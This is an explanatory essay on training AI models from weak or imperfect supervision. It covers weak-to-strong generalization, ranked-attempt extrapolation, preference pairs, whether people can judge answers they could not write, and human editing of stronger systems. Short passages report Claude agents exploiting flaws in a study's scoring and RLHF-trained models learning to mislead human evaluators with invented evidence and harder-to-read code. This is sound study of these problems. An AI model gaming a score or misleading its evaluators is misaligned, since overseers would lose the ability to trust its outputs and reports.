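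The editors left 57% of the Russian drafts and 6% of the German ones unchanged. Unchanged drafts contain no preference, but they are still useful for SFT here because they came from another system that translated into Russian far better than the untrained model.

The combined method scored significantly higher than the editors' own versions in both languages. This may be because the pairs show which features of machine translation editors remove, and the model then avoids those features more consistently than the editors did. The scores were automatic, though, and Berger and colleagues didn't ask people to confirm the ranking. The editors' changes also raised the drafts' scores, so these editors could still improve the answers.

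## Whether a model can surpass the people whose answers it learned from

Berger and colleagues' best translation model scored higher than the human edits it had learned from. So a model isn't necessarily limited to the quality of the answers its supervisor can write or edit. How far it can surpass the supervisor depends mainly on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes and what the model could already do before training.

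### Mistakes that cancel out

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to play chess by imitating people, using data from about a billion games on the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models were not given the rules. Each then played 300 games against a chess program, and the first two both reached ratings of around 1500, higher than anyone they had imitated.

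The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a language model uses the probabilities it assigns to possible next moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigned. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its teachers, because its average performance is the average of theirs. At low temperatures, it effectively takes a vote among them. Weak players may blunder at key moments, but they do so in different ways, so the good move often gets the most votes.

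Editors' mistakes can cancel in the same way. Suppose 32 words could fill one place in a translation, and only one is right. If 30% of editors choose the right word and the rest spread their choices evenly over the 31 wrong ones, each wrong word gets only about 2.3%. A model that imitates the editors at temperature 1 is right 30% of the time, but one that picks the editors' most common choice is always right.

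Now suppose the Portuguese word is "pretender", which means "to intend". If 40% of editors write "pretend" and 30% write "intend", a model that picks the most common word is always wrong. Picking the most common answer removes mistakes that differ from editor to editor, but it can make a mistake more frequent when many editors share it.

The third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data wasn't varied enough. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. In positions common enough to measure, the stronger group's moves did vary less. The researchers also point out that a model's ability to cancel out errors in its training data doesn't show that it can find solutions no expert could have devised.

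*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with invented facts. Each of 100 simulated sources knew only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, yet a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. Real non-experts often share misconceptions, so the researchers also tried sources that wrote mostly about topics they knew. With enough of these specialists, the model's answers were almost perfect, even when each specialist knew just 1% of the facts.

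The model could also combine two facts from different specialists to answer questions that none of them could have answered alone. It scored 34% on these questions, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and it scored over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

Editors who change only what they understand are much like these specialists. The passages they leave alone match what the model already writes, so the model learns mostly from edits by people who know the subject. SFT on the edited answers alone is enough for this. A group of editors can therefore teach a model more than any one of them knows, unless they all miss the same faults.

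### Drawing out what the model already knows

A supervisor may not need to teach a strong model how to do a task. Feedback may only need to show which of its abilities to use. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with small models in the role of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was

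share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the largest students often recovered more than half. With the weakest supervisor, the largest student recovered about 25%, but nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.

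The results were much worse for reward models, where the student learned from a weaker model's labels to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, combined with stopping at the best moment, raised this to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels. This weakens the case for comparisons, because the experiment tests what a strong model learns from a weak judge's comparisons.

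In 2026, Anthropic studied a similar problem on a chat dataset, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work. But Anthropic found that the agents exploited flaws in the scoring, and The Decoder reported that the improvement disappeared in production.

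How much a student gains depends on whether it can predict the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues compared supervisors that were equally accurate on a set of science questions. One kind used a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and barely improved on it. The student did far better than supervisors whose mistakes were random.

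Ordinary weak models fell in between. Students agreed with these supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. But Burns and colleagues warn that large language models may copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's, because they learn from so much human writing. They also note that the students had probably seen similar questions answered well in pretraining, which would make the students' abilities unusually easy to draw out.

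This could make a weak editor's corrections more useful than they look. If the editor adds a missing check to a few simple proofs, a strong model may start checking its harder proofs too, including ones the editor couldn't follow. SFT on the edited proofs could be enough to cause this. But it works only if the model can already make such checks and isn't making them, so corrections will help less if earlier training has already taught the model to use what it knows.

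### Extrapolating from ranked attempts

Even poor attempts can show what improvement looks like if someone ranks them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, developed T-REX, a method for learning from such rankings. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 attempts by a program at different stages of training and ranked them by score. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model to give higher rewards to clips from better attempts. A new agent practised for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward, without seeing the game score. Unlike Ibarz and colleagues' agents, it received no further feedback while it practised.

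The imitation method in the table learned to copy the same recordings.

| Game | Best recorded attempt | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best recorded attempt in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. If the better attempts at Breakout destroy more bricks, the reward model can learn that destroying bricks is good, and the agent can then destroy more than any recorded attempt did.

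Extrapolation works only if whatever separates bad attempts from mediocre ones also separates mediocre attempts from excellent ones. In Hero, extrapolation failed completely. In Pong, the reward model came to give higher rewards to long games with no clear winner. The Q*bert result was partly luck. The learned reward didn't track the real score well, but the agent found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge.

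The rankings don't have to be perfect. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare the recordings, 63% to 88% of the labels were right, depending on the game. T-REX still did better than the recorded attempts in five of the eight games.

### Weak pairs for a strong model

DPO can similarly extrapolate from pairs of texts. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) began with a model that wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But when they used DPO to make the model prefer three headings over two, it learned to add headings without learning when to stop, and wrote 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading.

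Training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model over answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 57.5. Preference data from much larger models gave almost the same result, 63.0. The 8-billion-parameter model improved to 59.3 even when the preferred answers came from a model that scored 45.8 and the rejected answers came from a still weaker one.

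Geng and colleagues prove that this can work for a simple classifier, where each model is a direction in space and better models point closer to the ideal direction. Let α₀ be the student's closeness to the ideal (1 is perfect), and α_c and α_r the closeness of the better and worse teachers. With suitable training, the student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how closely the difference between the two teachers' mistakes aligns in direction with the student's own mistakes. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, their closeness values are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the teachers can improve the student only if the overlap is below 0.12. If the mistakes point in random directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs will improve the student.

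Systematic mistakes can break this condition. If the better teacher makes exactly the student's kind of mistakes and the worse teacher's mistakes are unrelated, the overlap is about 0.48, and training initially makes the student worse. But if both teachers make the student's kind of mistakes, most of the effect cancels, leaving an overlap of about −0.08, and the student improves.

The same distinction matters for corrections. If an editor always overlooks a certain statistical error, it appears in both the draft and the edited version, so preference training neither reinforces nor discourages it. But if an editor always replaces "intend" with "pretend", the mistake appears only in the preferred version, and preference training reinforces it. SFT on the edited answers teaches the model to imitate both kinds of mistake.

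Extrapolation needs both the original answer and the edited one, because the edited version alone doesn't show how the editor changed it. It might also get around the editing limit, because a supervisor who can't improve a strong model's answers could correct a weaker model's answers, and the developer could train the strong model on the pairs. Geng and colleagues suggest collecting light human edits of weak models' answers but haven't tested this.

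Their other results suggest some limits. The student learned more from pairs with a larger difference in quality, up to about half a point on a five-point scale, so very small edits may teach it little. The lessons must also still apply at the stronger model's level. If the supervisor mostly fixes grammar that the strong model already gets right, the pairs won't help it write better proofs.

### Copying mistakes in generated text

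A correction is a text, so it gives the student much more to copy than the simple labels used in most of Burns and colleagues' experiments. More recent experiments show that students can still surpass weak teachers even with more to copy. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning texts written by much weaker models substantially improved a stronger model's reasoning. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), strong models learned from records of a weak model's actions in interactive tasks and consistently outperformed that model.

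Preference pairs can work for reasoning too. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) compared two sets of pairs for training a student model with DPO. In one set, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both texts. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning was treated as better than a 3-billion-parameter model's. Both sets improved the student by a similar amount.

But strong students also copy wrong answers. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes this problem in mathematics and warns that simply discarding the answers that seem wrong can leave questions too poor to prepare the student for hard ones. Its two-stage method improved both the answers and the choice of questions, and recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models. Corrections could also leave a poor set of questions if supervisors skip the ones they find difficult.

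*ErrOPD* (2026) shows that students may copy only part of a mistake. It trained a teacher to replace the seventh product code in a list with a particular made-up code in 18.5% of its answers. The student wrote its own lists and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each next token. With a training objective that pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, the student learned to depart from the real code but not to write the teacher's false one. In another test, the teacher made a mistake in 48% of its answers, and the student made the same mistake in 25% after 42 training steps.

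Training on preference pairs can fail even when the preferred answers are better on average. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that one set of pairs from a 7-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model lowered a stronger student's score by 1.3 points on questions that require several facts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) warns that differences in length, formatting or style can outweigh differences in correctness. If one model writes all the preferred answers and they are usually longer, the student may just learn to write more. Light edits should reduce this problem because both versions share most of their text, but an editor who always shortens answers will also teach the student to write shorter ones.

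A student can do better than its teacher only where the two disagree. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that the expected gain depends on how much they disagree, and that a student is more likely to surpass its teacher if it learns the teacher's average prediction. This is another form of error cancellation. Averaging removes variation but leaves any consistent bias, which is why the kind of mistake the teacher makes matters so much.

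*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple type of prediction model. The student can filter out a teacher's scattered errors, but the teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can perform. Training the student to match such a teacher can even make it discard useful information it could otherwise have learned.

One way to protect the student is to limit how much it learns from the weak teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against training too much on weak labels, and *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method for learning which labels to trust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes training the student again on the examples where it is most confident.

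Relying on the student's confidence works best when its mistakes differ from its supervisor's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes much of the gain in weak-to-strong training to differences in what the two models have learned. If a student has already learned the supervisor's misconception from human writing, it may be just as confident in the wrong answer.

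## Whether people can judge answers they could not have written

Comparisons can replace corrections only if supervisors can judge answers that are better than any they could write or produce by editing. The clearest examples of this come from mathematics.

### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem in algebraic geometry. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026).

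The conjecture is about maps that take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches space there. If it isn't zero, the map sends points close to that one to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another map of this kind can undo it.

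The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the check, which is extremely quick. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for instance, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

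Finding the map is harder than checking it. The determinant of a map this complicated could have 1,299 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to vanish. A general map of the same degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of its three formulas. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof checker in an entry dated the day of the announcement.

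Anyone who can calculate a determinant can judge an answer to this problem, even though generations of mathematicians failed to find one. They would find it much harder to correct an answer that is nearly right, because changing a coefficient to remove one unwanted term will usually create others.

This case is special because the check is short and covers everything that matters, so a persuasive explanation can't make a wrong map pass. But a program can usually run such a check, as in DeepSeek's training, and then developers don't need people to compare answers. The check also only passes or fails a map, so it can't rank two failed attempts.

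Most work can't be checked completely. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while seeing whether it works takes little time. But clicking through the pages won't show whether the site stores passwords safely. Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people will find it very hard to evaluate an entire code base written by a model, because it may contain many subtle bugs. Leike proposes having another model point out possible bugs, since confirming a bug is easier than finding one.

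### Wentworth's objection

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks people draw too broad a lesson from problems whose solutions are easy to check. The P versus NP question concerns only such problems, so it can't show that checking is easier than solving in general. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gives an example where checking is harder. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

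One commenter below the post replies that a supervisor doesn't have to judge every possible program. If they can't tell whether a program stops, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Another commenter mentions that products of two primes are easy to make and hard to recognise. But whoever made the number can supply the two primes, as with 8,051 earlier, which makes the check easy.

This reply works when supervisors know that they don't understand an answer and can refuse it. A supervisor who must choose between two answers can't refuse both unless the project allows it, as HelpSteer3-Preference does. Supervisors also don't always know when they don't understand an answer. Wentworth answers that the hard cases are those where someone, or some process, is looking for answers that will fool the person checking.

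In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies the argument to ordinary purchases. Wentworth expects that people who thoroughly research any object in their house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, will usually find it worse than it could have been, in ways they would have paid to avoid but never thought to check. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that don't affect sales. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate research to AI. A commenter reports the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever features they hadn't noticed.

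Hidden flaws don't show that judging is as hard as producing. Someone who can't tell what's wrong with a refrigerator certainly can't build a better one, so they may still be better at judging refrigerators than at building them, though perhaps not good enough for their judgment to be of much use.

The argument also applies to corrections, because an editor, like a judge, has to understand the model's answer before improving it. As another commenter points out, people who write something themselves can stay within what they understand, while people who check someone else's work have to take whatever they are given. If Wentworth is right, this favors demonstrations over judgments and corrections.

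### Judges that don't know the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can judge answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, such as how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. They also wrote full solutions, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench, after correcting its reference answers. GPT-4 had written those answers, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

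Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people with access to the reference solutions marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and had to choose the correct one. The researchers already knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

The table shows how well the judges' choices agreed with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Leaving ties aside, a kappa of 0.3 here means that judges chose the correct answer about 65% of the time.

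| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Could answer, with reference | Couldn't answer, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Every judge did much worse on questions it had answered wrongly. A human-written solution restored most of the agreement, so the judges mainly lacked the answer, though those questions may also be harder to judge. Without the solution, four of the five still did somewhat better than chance, so they may be slightly better at judging answers than at writing them.

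Working out an answer first could make a supervisor's judgments worse. When GPT-4o used its own wrong answer as the reference, its agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16. A human supervisor who is sure of a wrong answer may similarly reject a right one because it differs from their own.

The judges in this experiment are old models. Newer models can answer more of the questions, so the problem should first appear on harder questions, but it may not go away. Don-Yehiya and colleagues saw a milder version in the much newer Gemini 3 Flash, which judged revisions less accurately when it couldn't have fixed the error on its own.

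Krumdick and colleagues didn't test how well people judge answers without the solutions. Even with the solution, all three markers gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of answers. Neither verdict had a majority on another 14%, and the researchers left those answers out.

### Answers trained to win approval

The limit on what a supervisor can judge may also change during training. RLHF rewards whatever people approve of, including mistakes they don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

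In a reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Participants earned more money for correct decisions.

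The reading model had two versions, one trained with a reward model based on general chat preferences and the other with a reward model based on people's verdicts on this task. In programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Human verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
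|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models little or no more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The trained reading model backed up wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one case, its program passed every test the human evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the higher approval wasn't due to less effort.

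*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) showed that the original study's training had serious flaws. The code cut each passage to about a tenth of the average passage length, so in 86–88% of cases the reading model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models were not given the passage. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

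Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

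The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the reward model has the information it needs. It's more relevant to cases where supervisors can't judge the answers. A reward model without access to the passage can't tell right answers from wrong ones, much like a supervisor who doesn't know enough about the subject, and training against that reward model made the answers harder for people to judge.

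The figures from before RLHF don't depend on these flaws. People choosing between two answers were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in the three minutes they had. They were limited more by time than by skill, and a developer can pay people to spend longer.

### Weak demonstrations and weak comparisons

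*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) most directly tests which kind of feedback holds up better when the supervisor is weak. The same weak supervisors, which were small language models in the main experiments, provided both demonstrations and comparisons.

The researchers divided each set of questions in half. They trained a small model on correct answers to one half and had it write demonstrations, mistakes included, for the other half. They trained a second copy to choose the better of two answers. A larger model then learned from the demonstrations by SFT and from the comparisons by DPO.

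The tasks were solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), writing database queries (BIRD), and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca). In all four settings, the student trained with SFT on the supervisor's demonstrations did better than the supervisor, but not as well as a student trained on correct demonstrations.

DPO was then supposed to improve the student further, but it added little or nothing and sometimes made the student worse. The last column of the table gives the approximate range of the students' scores after SFT and after several rounds of further training with either DPO or the researchers' own method, described below.

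| Task | Supervisor's parameters | Student's parameters | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2 billion | 7 billion | 35–39% correct |
| GSM8K | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66–72% correct |
| BIRD | 2 billion | 70 billion | 36–44% correct |
| SaferPaca | 2 billion | 7 billion | 59–67% win rate |

The DPO results benefited from filtering, because the researchers used only the 15% of comparisons in which the judge was most confident. In the first setting, one round of DPO on those comparisons gave an accuracy of 36%. Using all the comparisons gave 32%, which is lower than the student's score after SFT alone.

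To find out why DPO had failed, Ye and colleagues replaced the small judge with one that always chose correctly. DPO then improved even a student that had learned from the weak demonstrations, so those demonstrations alone hadn't caused the failure.

The judges may have been weaker than their size suggests. They had learned to tell correct answers from drafts that a small model wrote partway through its training, but then had to choose between two answers from a larger model, whose mistakes probably looked different. Still, Burns and colleagues' student models also recovered much less of the gap when they learned from a weak model's preferences than when they learned from its labels on most other tasks.

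### Over-optimization

Ye and colleagues blame over-optimization, which means training so hard towards an imperfect score that the true quality falls while the score keeps rising. The model that DPO aims for has the same form as the target in Misra and colleagues' theory, with the score r(y) that the comparisons imply for answer y in place of the edit cost:

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

A small β lets the student move far from its starting point. Suppose almost all of a model's answers are mediocre and score 0. One in 100 is excellent and scores 1. One in 10,000 is wrong but written in a way that fools the judge, and scores 2.

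| β | Mediocre | Excellent | Wrong but convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 73.4% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 21.2% | 31.7% | 47.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

At first, loosening the restriction mostly produces more excellent answers. As it is loosened further, convincing wrong answers predominate, although they were extremely rare initially. If the judge correctly scored them 0, the smallest β would be the best choice, with 99.6% excellent answers.

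The mathematics experiments followed the same pattern. With perfect comparisons, the student improved more as β got smaller. With the weak judge's comparisons, small values of β made the student worse, and only a narrow range of larger values helped. But a large β keeps the student close to its starting point, and this student started with many mistakes to unlearn, which it had copied from the weak demonstrations.

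The judging limit therefore has to account for rare mistakes, even when a judge is right about most pairs. In the example, the judge goes wrong on only one answer in 10,000, and hard training still finds that answer.

### Using comparisons to replace demonstrations

The same comparisons were more useful when Ye and colleagues used them to improve the demonstrations. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

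1. Divide the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each half by SFT.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it wasn't trained on, since on its own half it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had memorised.
3. Ask the weak supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the supervisor prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the data per round, starting with the most confident choices.
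5. Train a new student from scratch on the updated data.

Suppose 40% of the demonstrations and 50% of the new answers are correct, independently. If the supervisor picks the correct answer 70% of the time when only one is correct, accepting all their choices raises the share of correct demonstrations to 55%. Replacing every demonstration with the new answer, without asking the supervisor, would give 50%. In the experiments, replacing demonstrations without comparisons made the students worse, so even a weak judge's choices were useful.

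Refinement did better than DPO in all four settings. Based on the ranges in the first table, it led by at most about 4 points in the first setting and 8 in any setting. It probably did better because a wrong comparison does limited damage in refinement. The comparison adds one bad answer to the training data, and SFT imitates that answer along with thousands of others. DPO can push the student far towards whatever the judge overrates. Many more rounds of refinement could still fill the data with convincing mistakes.

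Ye and colleagues repeated the test with human supervisors who were limited by time rather than skill. Online workers spent one to two minutes writing a response to each of 1,000 everyday instructions, and 30 seconds to a minute on each comparison. The student had 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the results. Refinement again improved the student quickly over two rounds. DPO with a small β improved it at first and then stalled, while DPO with a large β improved it only slowly.

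Workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human-written one for more than 20% of the instructions. One person had explained a "random forest" as a forest that isn't on any map, and a worker replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine learning method. This is good evidence that people can recognise answers they couldn't have written, at least not in two minutes. The results also looked most like the simulations with weak demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so judging seems to have remained fairly easy under time pressure. In the second round, though, workers chose the model's answers less often, perhaps because those answers had become harder to evaluate.

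These experiments suggest that comparisons aren't necessarily safer than demonstrations when supervision is weak. When the supervisors were small models, students trained on their demonstrations outperformed them, while training on their comparisons with DPO helped little and sometimes hurt. The comparisons became useful when they were used only to choose which text the student should imitate. Ye and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which might work better or worse than DPO.

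They also did not ask any supervisor to edit an answer. But refinement is much like correction, since it replaces an answer with a better version and trains the student on the result. In refinement, though, the student writes the better version and the supervisor only has to approve it. Ye and colleagues suggest combining people's demonstrations with the model's answers when each is partly right, which would require the supervisor to edit, as in correction.

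## What happens when people edit the work of systems as good as they are or better

If people can correct answers only up to the level of their own writing, editing a better system's work should not improve it and may make it worse. A fair test scores the system's own work, the editors' work without the system, and the system's work after editing, all on the same tasks. The first two scores show whether the system or the editors are stronger alone, and comparing the third with the first shows whether editing helped. The judges should be people who did none of the editing and don't know which version is which, since editors will tend to favor their own wording.

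### Overriding a stronger system

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table shows how the combination did against the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

| Results | Combination against the better of the two |
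|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |
| People stronger alone | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |

Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64, so people usually gained from the AI's help. But when the AI was stronger than the person, it would have done better alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used equally accurate AI on different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were 55% accurate and the two together 69%. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people were 81% accurate and the two together 90%. This may be because people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

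In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an editor receives an answer and can keep it or change it. But a hotel review is either fake or genuine, so changing the AI's verdict always either fixes an error or makes one. Suppose the AI is right a share a of the time, and people change a share h of its wrong verdicts and a share f of its right ones. They improve on the AI only if

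h(1 − a) > f a

When an AI is right 73% of the time, people's edits raise accuracy only if they are more than 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one, and at 95% that threshold rises to 19. Someone with a ratio of 5 would therefore improve the first system's results and worsen the second's, despite being equally good at the task in both cases. Similarly, Tucker and colleagues' simulated editor made more mistakes as the model improved.

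Editing a text is more forgiving because an editor can change one word and keep the rest, and a change to a correct sentence may well leave it correct. Creation tasks, in which people produce open-ended content such as text or images, are closer to this kind of editing than decision tasks are. The average gain on creation tasks was 0.19, which could be due to chance because it comes from only 34 results, but the results were significantly better than those on decision tasks.

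That difference may have as much to do with who was stronger as with the type of task. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up on generative AI, found that the AI was clearly better than people on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally on creation tasks. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers. Only 171 of the results include a score for the AI alone, and in those the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 on average. So the loss hasn't gone away with newer systems, but most experiments can't detect it because they don't measure how the AI does alone.

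### Human translations that systems can beat

Translation allows a closer test, because professionals routinely edit machine drafts, which is called post-editing, and the systems now translate as well as many of the people who edit their drafts.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared human translations from a respected dataset with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter model. Two automatic scorers rated each translation against the original sentence. For translations into English, ALMA outscored the human version 73% of the time on one scorer and 60% on the other. For translations out of English, the human versions scored slightly higher on average.

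Like DeepSeek, the researchers believe that imitation caps a model's performance. They therefore took the human, GPT-4 and ALMA translations of each sentence, marked the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trained ALMA further on these pairs. Their method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), drops DPO's comparison with the starting model and adds an SFT term for the preferred translation. The table shows average scores from one of the scorers on separate test sentences.

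| Translations | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.1 | 83.5 |
| ALMA before further training | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| After SFT on the preferred versions | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| After DPO | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| After CPO | 82.4 | 85.7 |

Preferences helped here only when combined with imitation, which fits Berger and colleagues' results with human edits. But the table doesn't compare preferences with imitating people, because the preferred version often came from a model. ALMA had already learned from human translations and still outscored the human translations into English, so imitation hadn't strictly limited it to their quality.

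The same scorers were used to choose the training pairs and grade the results, which could have favoured CPO. But in a small blind test on Chinese sentences, bilingual raters also preferred the CPO model, giving it 5.16 out of 6, compared with 4.86 for ALMA before the extra training.

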